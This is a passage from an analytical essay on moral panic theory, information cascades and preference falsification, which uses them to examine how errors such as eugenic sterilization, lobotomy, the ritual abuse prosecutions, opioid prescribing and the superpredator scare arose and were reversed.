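Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three explanations of where panics come from, which a reference article from EBSCO labels grassroots, elite-engineered and interest group. In the grassroots explanation, ordinary people are already afraid, and journalists and politicians respond to them. In the elite-engineered explanation, powerful people stir up fear on purpose, for instance to distract the public or justify more control. In the interest-group explanation, the main promoters are professions, campaigners, police forces or news organizations, which may sincerely believe in the threat and also gain from it.

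Garland sees the reaction to the Mods and Rockers as mostly grassroots. At the other extreme, he describes record producers who tried to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy to get free publicity for their music.

The McMartin case began with one mother's complaint, which fits the grassroots explanation, but the interest-group explanation better accounts for the case's size because the police and a clinic spread the accusations. The elite explanation is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence that leaders knew they were exaggerating, and the court in the Michaels case found no such bad faith.

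The superpredator scare is harder to classify because an academic and several magazines spread the idea, but many Americans already had good reason to fear teenage violence. Regular opinion polls would help distinguish the explanations, since public fear should rise before press coverage in a grassroots panic and after it in the other two kinds.

### A good fit and a poor one

| Criterion | Ritual abuse | Lobotomy |
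|---|---|---|
| Concern | Parents and officials feared organized abuse of children | Doctors worried about overcrowded hospitals and wretched patients |
| Hostility | Strong, toward the accused | No feared enemy |
| Consensus | Wide among therapists and prosecutors, less so among jurors | Partial, with prominent doctors opposed from the start |
| Disproportion | Investigators found no organized cults | Doctors exaggerated a benefit, not a danger |
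| Volatility | Spread from 1983 and faded in the 1990s | Rose and fell over about twenty years |

The ritual abuse scare fits all five criteria fairly well. Garland regards the satanic abuse scare that reached Britain in the early 1990s as entirely delusional, though he points out that people were still in prison because of it. He separates it from ordinary child abuse, which is real and would have led to new controls even without a panic. The theory therefore fits the belief in cults much better than it fits the general alarm about abuse. Ross Cheit's objections concern cases where there were no cults but a particular defendant may have been guilty.

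Public attention to a moral panic is also more volatile than the panic's consequences. The Kellers stayed in prison in Texas until 2013, long after most people had stopped worrying about satanic day-care centers. Most of the laws that sent more juveniles to adult courts also outlasted the fear of superpredators.

The enthusiasm for lobotomy resembles a moral panic only in its rise and fall. According to the publisher's summary of Johnson's *American Lobotomy*, people hailed the operation as a "miracle cure" in 1935 and condemned its practitioners for barbarity twenty years later. But it was not a panic, because supporters were offering hope to patients they pitied.

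Cohen's later work on denial is more useful here. Denial is the opposite of panic, a failure to react when there is good reason to. Cohen distinguished literal denial (nothing happened), interpretive denial (something happened, but it isn't what it looks like) and implicatory denial (it happened, but it doesn't matter much). Freeman and Watts came close to interpretive denial when they took a patient's confusion as a sign of success, and psychiatrists who played down personality changes after surgery came close to implicatory denial.

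Prohibition doesn't fit well either, because temperance campaigning lasted a century, too long to be called volatile. Garland would call it a moral crusade, in which one group tries to raise its standing by having its way of life declared superior. He cites Joseph Gusfield's study of the temperance movement as an example of this approach.

### Counting articles

Gretchen Diefenbach and her colleagues studied how the American popular press portrayed lobotomy from 1935 to 1960. According to a student summary, 1cademy's *Measuring the Lobotomy's Presence in the Media*, they read the articles in blocks of years to identify the main themes and had people rate articles from 1 to 5.

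Diefenbach's team divided press coverage of lobotomy into three periods, according to the Human Rights Research Center's *A Procedure Gone Wrong* (2025). From 1935 to 1944, the press favored the operation and often sensationalized it. From 1945 to 1954, reports were more divided and began to cover complications and deaths. From 1955 to 1960, the press lost interest. The team concluded that biased reporting might have helped lobotomy spread so quickly.

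The dates support only part of this conclusion. Elliot Valenstein put the peak of American lobotomy between 1949 and 1952, well after the press had become more critical. Early praise may have helped the operation become established, but several years of mixed coverage did not stop its growth. Hospital superintendents may also have paid more attention to their colleagues and budgets than to magazines.

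The Marshall Project did a simpler count of the word "superpredator". It searched 40 leading newspapers and magazines from 1995 to 2000, found 281 mentions, and sorted them by whether they challenged the idea. More than three in five mentions did not challenge it. The rest included opinion articles against the theory, outraged letters from readers, and news reports that quoted several dissenters. The word appeared most often in commentary, editorials and newsmagazines.

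The Marshall Project calls its review non-scientific and an undercount. Even so, 281 mentions of "superpredator" in 40 publications over five years is only about seven per publication, which seems low for such a well-known word. The count leaves out warnings that didn't use the word, such as those of the criminologist James Alan Fox, so it may understate how common the idea was. It also doesn't measure how many people saw each mention. The Chicago Tribune gave its entire opinion page to a reprint of DiIulio's essay, which probably mattered more than several passing references.

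The press also helped correct the error. In February 1998 the Tribune reported that superpredators had failed "to grow into forecast proportions", and many other newspapers ran similar stories by the end of the decade.

### Why coverage may not be the cause

Press coverage can be out of line with events. The Marshall Project cites a study that found the evening news on the three national networks carried fewer than 100 crime stories a year at the start of the 1990s and more than 500 by the end. Juvenile murder arrests fell steeply for most of that time. But this mismatch does not show that coverage caused people to change their minds or legislators to change the law.

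One difficulty is that public opinion can shape coverage. Anderson, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in newspaper coverage of mental illness from 2008 to 2016*, examined articles that 27 English newspapers published on two randomly chosen days a month, during a campaign pressing the papers to stop stigmatizing mentally ill people. They point out that coverage might also have improved because readers had already become more tolerant and wanted different stories. An editor in 1996 who thought readers feared teenage criminals had a similar reason to print DiIulio's warnings about them.

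Coverage and opinion can also have the same cause. *Cutting Out Worry*, a thesis on the popularization of lobotomy, argues that from 1936 Freeman influenced favorable press coverage of the operation while promoting it to his colleagues. If he was persuading doctors directly, lobotomies and friendly articles would have increased together even if no doctor had read the articles. In the juvenile case, the common cause was the rise in murders, which had led most legislatures to act before the word "superpredator" spread.

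Some evidence suggests that the press influences opinion. *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement* cites research showing that the problems people consider most important tend to be the ones the media have been covering. Repetition can also make a claim seem more plausible, a process called an availability cascade. But a voter can think youth crime is important without concluding that children should be sent to adult prisons.

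The Marshall Project describes a case that links coverage more directly to legislation. In 1978, Governor Hugh Carey of New York read a sensational newspaper story about Willie Bosket, a 15-year-old who had killed two people on the subway. Carey immediately called a special session of the legislature, which removed many juvenile court protections. Even here, he might have acted because of the killings themselves. A better test would compare places where coverage differed for reasons unrelated to crime, just as Purdue's marketing was much more limited in five states because of their old prescription rules.

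### Objections to the theory

Critics object that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without an agreed measure of the danger. In Garland's own example, some British politicians spoke of a wider social collapse in February 2007, after a spate of gun crime killed five people, several of them teenagers in London. Police figures showed murder and gun crime falling, and Garland treats the episode as a classic moral panic. But he adds in a note that murders had been rising over the previous two decades. The alarm looks less excessive against that longer trend.

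Some skeptics go further and argue that sociologists can only compare one representation of a problem with another. Garland replies that researchers can measure rates of conduct, damage and even risk reasonably well, though they cannot settle moral disagreements the same way. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* likewise argues that researchers can test empirically whether people have exaggerated a threat. This reply works well for the superpredator forecast but less well for threats that are hard to count.

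The label "moral panic" can also be used to dismiss people whose alarm is justified. When British criminologists applied it to fear of street robbery in the 1970s, critics accused them of ignoring the victims. The historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He found so much of it, and such bad material, that he tried to raise concern instead. Dismissing early reports of incest as hysteria would also have been a mistake, though the psychiatric textbooks of the 1970s would have supported doing so.

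Moral sympathy affects how scholars use the term too. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics declined to apply it to the American reaction, although they recognized most of its features. EBSCO's article excludes the attacks on the ground that they did not threaten a specific social value. Garland suspects that the experts did not want to express skepticism amid so much grief. He would keep the concept but thinks it needs an accompanying account of what a fitting reaction would be. Without one, a writer can call any strong reaction a panic and never say how much concern would have been right.

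A third objection is that the theory describes a time when there were few newspapers and television channels. Since the 1960s, many more outlets have appeared, experts have become more willing to challenge alarming claims, and the supposed folk devils have gained defenders. Garland accepts that broad agreement has become rarer and that many scares now turn into culture wars, in which each side is outraged by the other. But he thinks real panics still occur, and cites the American alarm over child abuse.

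### Outrage online

Social media let researchers observe moral language spreading message by message. In 2017 William Brady and his colleagues analyzed 563,312 messages about three divisive political issues. They counted moral-emotional words, which carry both a moral judgment and a feeling. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. Brady's team called this pattern moral contagion. If the increase compounds with each word, a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get about 12 with one such word and about 17 with three.

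*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* examined about 600,000 Facebook posts and 227,000 Twitter posts by liberal and conservative news organizations. Each additional moral-emotional word in a post was associated with 10 to 17 percent more sharing.

In 2021 Burton, Cruz and Hahn argued in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* that the usual statistical tests are poorly suited to such noisy data. They tested for an absurd "XYZ contagion", in which messages spread further if they contain more of the letters X, Y and Z. MindBlog's *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2022) reports that they found this effect in four of six collections of messages, including tweets about COVID-19 and the 2016 American election. People don't share messages because of these letters, so the messages must have differed in some other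 way, perhaps in topic or author. A similar hidden difference could explain at least part of the effect of moral words.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues responded in 2025 with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, which presents a new analysis of 849,266 messages and a statistical summary of earlier studies. They registered their method in advance, so they could not try several analyses and report the most favorable one. This answers only part of the criticism, because a correlation that recurs in new data may still have a hidden cause. Retweeting a message is also very different from supporting a law.

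Experiments offer firmer evidence on the related question of how people judge others' outrage. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they posted and compared their answers with how outraged they seemed to readers. Readers overestimated the outrage, especially if they spent a lot of time following politics on social media. In the team's follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups and to think those groups more hostile and extreme.

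Counts of likes and shares may intensify moral panics. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes research in which people used these counts to judge which threats deserved their concern. An official who relied on social media to gauge public feeling could therefore mistake many people's mild annoyance for strong agreement.

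## Models and experiments on how a consensus forms and breaks

Moral panic theory describes what a surge of alarm looks like, but it doesn't explain why people who each have some evidence of their own end up agreeing on something false. Economists and sociologists have proposed two main explanations. People may copy others who seem to know more, or they may hide what they think to avoid disapproval. New evidence should break a consensus that comes from copying, but people who are hiding their views need to learn how many others privately agree with them.

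### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to follow the earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests.

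Suppose doctors are deciding whether to use a new operation, and each doctor's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time. The first doctor simply follows that evidence. The second can work out the first doctor's evidence from the choice. If the second doctor's own evidence agrees, both make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second doctor tosses a coin. The chances are therefore

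both right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595

both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195

one of each: 0.21

If the first two doctors agree, the odds that they are right are 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1. If the third doctor's own evidence points the other way, it gives odds of only 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, against them. The first two are still more likely to be right, with a probability of 57 percent, so the third doctor follows them. The fourth doctor knows that the third would have followed them whatever the third's own evidence showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and follows too, as does everyone after.

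If the first two doctors disagree, their choices cancel out and the third doctor starts afresh. This can't go on for long.

| Doctors who have chosen | In the right cascade | In the wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | under 0.1% |

The group settles on the wrong answer about 25 percent of the time, however many doctors join, compared with 30 percent for one doctor working alone.

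The figure depends on what undecided people do. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this research, assumes that they follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. The second doctor's choice then reveals more, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 15.5 percent.

The doctors would do far better if they pooled their evidence and went with the majority. Eleven doctors would be wrong about 8 percent of the time, 25 doctors less than 2 percent, and 101 doctors less than once in 10,000. In a cascade, almost all of this evidence goes to waste because the doctors' choices don't reveal it.

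A cascade is also easy to break, because the odds behind it stay at about 3 to 1 however many people join. If someone publishes a credible report against the operation, even one only as reliable as a single doctor's private evidence, the odds in favor drop to about 1.3 to 1. A doctor whose own evidence is also unfavorable now has good reason to refuse, so doctors' choices start to reveal their private evidence again.

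One public report may not be enough to correct a group's mistake, since the report can be wrong too. Bikhchandani and his colleagues calculated the effect of such reports when each person's evidence is right 75 percent of the time. By the thousandth person, the chance of being in the right cascade was 81 percent with no reports, 86 percent with an average of one, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

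The real-life examples are less conclusive. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This may have been a cascade that broke, or the villagers may simply have tried the corn and disliked it.

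The model also suggests that experts should sometimes choose later. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else immediately follows, and the group learns only what that person knew. If that person chooses late, they are more likely to trust their own evidence and break a mistaken cascade.

Of the six historical cases, the citations of Porter and Jick's letter on addiction look most like a cascade, because many authors seem to have copied the claim from earlier articles. The model fits lobotomy less well, because use of the operation kept growing despite early public criticism from prominent doctors.

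### Preference falsification

In a cascade, people believe what they appear to believe. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) studied what happens when people instead publicly express a preference that differs from their private one, which he called preference falsification. He defined a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot.

Kuran's model concerns a government and an opposition. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for full agreement with the government to 1 for full agreement with the opposition. Let S be the share of the public that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

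F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the social reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows with the number of people already on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. Kuran leaves out how much the person would gain from a change of government, because one person's support hardly affects whether it happens.

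Everyone therefore has a tipping point, a level of open opposition at which they will change sides. People who dislike the government most have the lowest tipping points.

This can hide how close a group is to revolt. Suppose ten people privately hate a law. The two boldest will each speak out if one other person does. The third needs to see two others speak, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody speaks, so support for the law looks unanimous. Then something angers the boldest person enough to speak alone. The second joins, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten are protesting.

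If the second person had needed to see two others protesting first instead of one, the protest would have stopped at one person. Before it began, an observer would have seen no difference between the two groups. Kuran's theory therefore predicts that some regimes will collapse suddenly and that outsiders will rarely know in advance which ones.

His main example is Iran. In a September 1977 study, 16 months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran gave the same explanation for why the East European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise.

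The theory is hard to test after a consensus collapses. People who sincerely changed their minds have a reason to claim they always had doubts, and Kuran warns that revolutions look inevitable in hindsight. John DiIulio kept warning about superpredators after the time he later gave for changing his mind. This would be preference falsification if his recollection is accurate, but nobody else can check his recollection.

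Secret votes are better evidence of private opinion than public statements are. The dry majorities in the years before national Prohibition came mostly from secret ballots, so many supporters must have wanted the ban at the time, even if some only pretended to. Preference falsification can therefore explain at most part of Prohibition's collapse.

### When the two mechanisms combine

A frightening claim can spread both because people believe it and because they are afraid to question it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, called this process an availability cascade. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily one can think of an example.

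The process usually starts with a striking event. People talk about it, so examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems greater. Those who know little accept the claim because others seem to. Skeptics keep quiet or go along to avoid disapproval, so their doubts go unheard and the claim looks even more plausible to everyone else. A cascade may stay within one region or profession.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term availability entrepreneurs for people who try to start such cascades to advance a cause, whether selfish or generous. Purdue Pharma's promotion of the claim that addiction was rare fits this description well. But Kuran and Sunstein stress that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples.

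They propose safeguards aimed mainly at regulators. Civil servants would have more protection from sudden public demands for new rules, and the public would have an easily accessible scientific database on risks. They also discuss peer review, cost-benefit analysis and closer oversight of risk regulation by Congress.

These measures would help most when the public is more frightened than the evidence warrants and officials know better. They would have done less about eugenic sterilization or lobotomy, where the mistake came from experts and the public put little pressure on them. A database also cannot help someone who knows the facts but is afraid to state them. An anonymous survey of professionals might help by showing that person how many colleagues share their doubts.

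### Punishing people you agree with

People often go along with a norm because they fear disapproval. It is harder to explain why people would punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) suggested in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people do this to convince others that their own support is sincere.

In a test of this idea, 52 students tasted three wines and graded them from A to F. The wines all came from the same bottle, but one had vinegar in it. Before grading, each student saw the marks of four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer. These tasters praised one of the two identical wines and marked the other below the vinegary one. After the student graded the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four and gave the identical wines the same mark.

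The researchers analyzed data from 51 students because they lost one student's data. Of the 51, 27 went along to some extent, marking the second of two identical wines below the first. Three marked it below the wine with vinegar.

Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability, with half the students grading publicly and half anonymously. Among students who had gone along with the group, those grading publicly gave the dissenter lower marks than they gave the tasters who had agreed with one another, while those grading anonymously gave the dissenter higher marks. Students who had not gone along gave the dissenter higher marks either way.

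The experiment had only 27 conformers, divided between the public and private versions, and the researchers inferred students' real opinions from the anonymous marks instead of asking them. But they found the same pattern in another experiment, in which people judged an academic text, and a third study found that observers took enforcers of a norm to be sincere believers. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) question how often enforcing a norm makes people look sincere outside the laboratory, citing accounts in which audiences quickly suspected that enforcers had something to hide.

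False enforcement makes an unpopular norm harder to break than Kuran's model suggests. In the ten-person example, the boldest person would have to face criticism from nine others who secretly agreed with him. Harsh treatment of dissenters is therefore poor evidence that a moral consensus is sincere.

### Overturning a convention

Damon Centola and his colleagues tested whether a determined minority can change a group's established convention. People online earned money by agreeing on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different one. Small minorities of confederates failed to change the group's choice, but larger minorities, still well short of half the group, succeeded.

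In this game nobody had a strong reason to prefer one name to another. James Andreoni and his colleagues studied a harder case, in which a norm gradually became bad for the people following it. They let groups settle on a common choice, then slowly changed the payoffs until most members would have gained if everyone had switched together. Anyone who switched before the others was penalized. Many groups kept the harmful norm. Letting members set the penalty themselves didn't solve the problem, because they set it too high. Groups did better when the researchers helped members see that others would also benefit from a change.

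### Evidence that crowds correct themselves

Most experiments on social influence show that people copy others, but they don't show that a bad choice can keep its lead. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that it usually can't. A bad choice keeps its lead only if the chance that each new person picks it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who picked it.

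Suppose 15 percent of people would choose a bad option if left alone, but 95 percent of the first group happen to choose it. If later groups give equal weight to their own judgment and to the choices of everyone before them, 55 percent of the second group choose it. If the groups are the same size, the overall share is then 75 percent, so 45 percent of the third group choose it. The crowd still influences each new group, but the bad option's overall share keeps falling.

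Van de Rijt found this pattern when he reanalyzed six earlier studies. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people matched lines by length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They gave the wrong answer 37 percent of the time when everyone before them had, but only 9 percent when one person had given the right answer. In a direct test of information cascades, participants guessed which of two urns a ball came from. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next guesses were wrong. The participants trusted their own evidence more than the cascade model assumes, which helped the group recover.

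He then ran a much larger experiment with 5,068 people recruited online. They answered seven questions with two options each, on subjects such as wallpaper, music, fictional election candidates and environmental ideas. People who answered without seeing others' choices picked the less popular option 31 to 41 percent of the time. Other participants saw false counts that initially gave that option about 93 percent of the votes, and about half of the first 100 people chose it. By the end, the more popular option had overcome the false lead and held a majority on all seven questions.

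Correction can fail when people rarely encounter the better option. In another version of the experiment, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer chose it for the new participant too. In this version, the worse option kept its lead on two of the seven questions, those about election candidates and environmental ideas. Van de Rijt expects the same problem where the media mostly cover what is already popular, where people suffer for dissenting, or where a choice is worth more when others make it too, as with some technologies.

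These conditions were common in the historical cases. A doctor in the late 1990s would have heard the case for opioids at company-funded courses and from sales representatives, and a McMartin parent who doubted the accusations might have feared seeming to side with an abuser. Van de Rijt's results therefore don't show that such errors would have corrected themselves. They suggest that investigators should look for whatever hid alternatives or made dissent risky, instead of blaming a general human tendency to copy others.

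He defines the better option as whichever one most people choose when they decide alone, whether or not it is true or right. If most people in 1925, deciding alone, would have approved of sterilizing the "feebleminded", his process would have led them back to that view even if opinion had first moved against it.

### What small stakes leave out

Van de Rijt paid each participant one dollar, whatever they answered. Willer's students received eight dollars or course credit, and the most they could expect to suffer was embarrassment over their judgment of wine. Nobody in either experiment risked losing a career, a professional license or a religious community. Greater risks might make people conform more, or might make them examine the evidence more carefully, so we can't infer from these studies how large the effects would be in a hospital or a courtroom.

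People may also hold moral convictions more firmly than opinions on matters of taste such as wallpaper. The Nebraska governor who vetoed a eugenics bill in 1913 objected on principle, and a list of other states' laws probably would not have changed his mind. But someone equally convinced on the other side might punish dissenters for years out of sincere belief, which a short game with strangers cannot reproduce.

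In the models, people also suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, as a farmer does after planting the wrong corn. But Carrie Buck was harmed by a mistake that judges, lawyers and doctors made, and it did not harm them. An experiment closer to her case would let some participants make choices that harmed others who had no say, but ethics committees would allow only very mild harms.

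## What exposed each error and what delayed the reversal

The delay in reversing a mistaken practice has two parts. The detection lag is the time from adoption until sound evidence of the error is public. The response lag is the time from then until practice or law changes. Better research can shorten the detection lag, but it may not shorten the response lag if the people in charge have other reasons to continue the practice.

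### Dating the six reversals

In the table, "sound evidence" means the first published finding, based on data or records, that contradicted a claim the practice depended on. This excludes early warnings without such data, even those that proved right.

| Case | Adoption | First sound contrary evidence | End of practice | Change of law | Detection lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
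| Eugenic sterilization | 1907, first state law | 1935, review of the Eugenics Record Office | 1981, Oregon | 1965–1983, state repeals | 28 years | 46 years to the last operation |
| Prohibition | 1919, ratification | 1931, Wickersham report | 1933 | 1933, repeal amendment | 12 years | 2 years |
| Lobotomy | 1936, first American operation | 1964, Canadian comparison | 1967, Freeman's last operation | No national law | 28 years | Most of the decline came before the evidence |
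| Ritual abuse prosecutions | 1983, McMartin | 1992, FBI specialist's findings | 1990s | 1994, New Jersey ruling | 9 years | 2 years to the ruling |
| Liberal opioid prescribing | 1996, OxyContin | 2001, change to OxyContin's label | Falling since about 2012, not ended | 2016–2018, new guideline and hospital standards | 5 years | About 11 years until prescribing fell |
| Superpredator scare | 1995, DiIulio's essay | 1998, press reports that the forecast had failed | Adult trials continue | 2005–2012, limits on sentences | 3 years | 7 years to the first limit |

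The error behind sterilization is the hardest to date. Cohen's *Imbeciles*, a history of the Buck case, describes how Raymond Pearl, a Johns Hopkins biologist and former eugenicist, attacked the field in a magazine in the fall of 1927, when doctors operated on Carrie Buck. Pearl called the eugenics literature a "mingled mess" but presented no evidence of his own. The Carnegie Institution, which funded the Eugenics Record Office, later appointed a committee that found the office's records deficient and its methods too subjective. A second committee reported in June 1935 that the office's research was worthless. The office had written the model law and supplied expert evidence against Buck, so 1935 is a reasonable date for the error's exposure.

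Detection could be dated earlier, to 1917, when Punnett's calculation showed that sterilization could not eliminate a recessive trait in any useful time. That would shorten the detection lag to 10 years and lengthen the response lag to 64. But Punnett assumed that feeblemindedness was a simple inherited trait, so he did not challenge the main factual premise.

The date when sterilization ended is also uncertain. Cohen dates Oregon's last forced sterilization to 1981, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Oregon State Board of Eugenics* also ends the program in that year. The University of Vermont's history of the Oregon program dates the last known order to 1978 and says only that the board considered no new cases after 1981. Three years matter little in a lag of more than four decades. Whether to measure the lag to the last operation matters more, since the practice was rare by then. Oregon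 sterilized 217 patients after 1967, according to another University of Vermont page. If the end is when the practice lost favor, which Cohen places in the 1960s, the lag is closer to 30 years. If it is when all coerced sterilization ended, 1981 is too early, because California was still pressing women prisoners into such operations as recently as 2010.

The Wickersham Commission's 1931 report is a cautious choice for the date when Prohibition's error was exposed. The Census Bureau published city homicide figures every year, and García-Jimeno argues that people learned from the rise in crime throughout the 1920s. If figures from about 1925 were enough to refute the promise of less crime, the response took eight years instead of two. Using 1933 as the end date also leaves out the states that stayed dry after repeal. García-Jimeno counts six, four of which allowed beer, while Jacks and his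 colleagues count eight.

The first strong evidence that lobotomy did not help patients leave the hospital was McKenzie and Kaczanowski's comparison in 1964. Earlier controlled studies, in 1951 and 1954, had largely favored the operation. Freeman did his last operation in 1967, but by then he was one of the few still doing the transorbital version. Surgeons continued to do smaller brain operations after 1967.

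In the ritual abuse cases, Kenneth Lanning of the FBI reported in 1992 that he knew of no evidence for a large satanic conspiracy. Systematic surveys did not appear until the British and American reports of 1994, the year of the Michaels ruling. The national center for child abuse prosecutions had already warned against the faulty interview methods in 1987, before most of the experiments had been done.

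The case for opioids rested on two factual claims, which failed at different times. The claim that OxyContin was hard to abuse had lost official support by 2001, when the FDA removed it from the label. The claim that long-term opioids relieve chronic pain better than other drugs was not strongly tested until the SPACE trial of 2018. The CDC had told doctors to prefer other treatments two years before that trial, so the response lag measured from it is negative.

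The superpredator forecast could have been refuted within a year. Zimring published his criticism of the arithmetic in August 1996, but he used existing figures, and the forecast could still have come true at that point. In February 1998, the Chicago Tribune reported that it had not come true. The Justice Department published its fuller account of the 1999 arrests in 2000.

The later errors mostly took less time to detect, but this is weak evidence that societies have become better at finding their mistakes. The superpredator forecast gave a number and a date, so it could be checked much sooner than a claim about heredity. The time between detecting an error and responding to it shows no such trend. Americans dropped Prohibition within a few years of learning that it had not reduced crime, but most of the laws that sent more juveniles to adult courts are still in force.

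### What exposed the errors

Victims' own accounts did the most to expose the error of sterilization, and especially to win redress. In North Carolina, Nial Ruth Cox's lawsuit exposed the program, and in Japan a victim's lawsuit led to an apology and payments. These accounts came decades late partly because many victims did not know they had been sterilized. Cohen reports that Virginia's doctors often did not tell patients about the operation, and that many later tried to have children and could not understand why they couldn't. In the ritual abuse cases, by contrast, many children said at first that nothing had happened, but investigators disregarded this testimony and interviewers kept asking.

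Outcome data mattered most for opioids. Death certificates recorded the rise in overdoses year after year, and this record was probably the main reason medical authorities changed their advice in 2016. Mental hospitals in the 1940s also had useful data, the discharge records of patients with and without lobotomies, but most researchers did not compare the two groups.

Courts did the most to end the ritual abuse prosecutions, though other courts had convicted the defendants. In the sterilization case, officials responded to adverse rulings by redrafting the law. When the superintendent of Virginia's institution asked for a sterilization law in 1921, his lawyer, Aubrey Strode, found that courts elsewhere had struck down every such law that was challenged. The hospital board dropped the idea, but it asked again two years later, and Strode wrote a narrower bill that could survive a challenge.

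The Supreme Court had another chance to examine the science in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* in 1942. Skinner's side argued that scientific authorities did not support the claim that criminal traits are inherited. The majority instead decided the case on the law's different treatment of theft and embezzlement. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that there were limits to a majority's power to "conduct biological experiments" on a minority, but declined to say what they were. Decades later William O. Douglas, who wrote the majority opinion, said he had thought sterilization laws constitutional if they had careful safeguards. A federal appeals court was still citing *Buck v. Bell* in 2001.

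Rival experts had the clearest effect in the Michaels case, where psychologists gave the New Jersey court research on how suggestive interviews produce false reports. Most neurosurgeons, including Freeman's partner James Watts, objected to transorbital lobotomy, but Freeman went on performing it for two decades.

The critics of eugenics won their argument with fellow scientists, but state hospitals kept sterilizing patients. The Carnegie Institution's new president, Vannevar Bush, asked Harry Laughlin to resign in June 1939 and effectively closed the Eugenics Record Office at the end of the year. Cohen's national counts show 1,183 sterilizations in 1944, 1,476 in 1946 and 1,526 in 1950. The hospitals could continue without the office because they already had the laws, the surgeons and a favorable Supreme Court ruling.

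These figures also contradict the rapid postwar decline that *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* describes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 32 States That Used to Sterilize Their Citizens* (2021) claims more cautiously that the Holocaust helped end popular support. That may be true of public opinion, but the hospitals were slow to stop sterilizing people. The German program was also public knowledge well before the war ended. Kaelber's *Eugenics*, a state-by-state record of American sterilization, notes that the New York Times covered the program in great detail even before it began in 1934. Delaware's per-capita sterilization rate was then a little under a quarter of Germany's, so Americans had good reason to notice the resemblance.

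Religious opponents seem to have done more than scientists to keep new sterilization laws from passing. In Colorado, where about 12 percent of the population was Catholic, church leaders and members helped defeat four bills in a row. In New Jersey, which was about 26 percent Catholic, they helped block a replacement for a law the state's courts had struck down. Unlike geneticists with a better theory of inheritance, the church objected to the operation on principle and had members in every district who could lobby a legislator.

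Failed predictions did the most damage to the superpredator theory. DiIulio had named the year 2000, so his prediction could be checked against that year's arrest counts from the FBI and the Justice Department. Prohibition also failed to deliver the drop in crime its supporters had promised, yet in 1928 voters still chose Hoover, who supported the ban. One reason may be that prohibitionists had set no deadline, so they could blame each bad year on weak enforcement.

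The arrival of a substitute mattered most for lobotomy, since chlorpromazine gave hospitals another way to treat severely ill patients. Substitutes for opioids, such as acetaminophen and ibuprofen, were already in every American pharmacy when OxyContin went on sale, and the SPACE trial later found that a treatment plan starting with such drugs worked at least as well as one starting with opioids. But these substitutes did little to curb opioid prescribing, because many doctors in the 1990s had come to see opioids as the proper treatment for serious pain.

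### Was evidence ever enough?

Evidence alone did not end the practice in any of the six cases. It came closest in the superpredator scare, where arrest figures discredited the forecast and its author withdrew it, but most of the laws stayed in force. The Supreme Court later limited the harshest sentences on grounds that did not depend on the forecast.

Lobotomy mostly declined before the best evidence appeared. Prohibition's repeal followed much bad news about crime, but also the start of the Depression. Some of the earliest defections from Prohibition had little to do with evidence. Crime had not yet peaked when New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, so García-Jimeno attributes that repeal mainly to city voters who had never thought drinking wrong.

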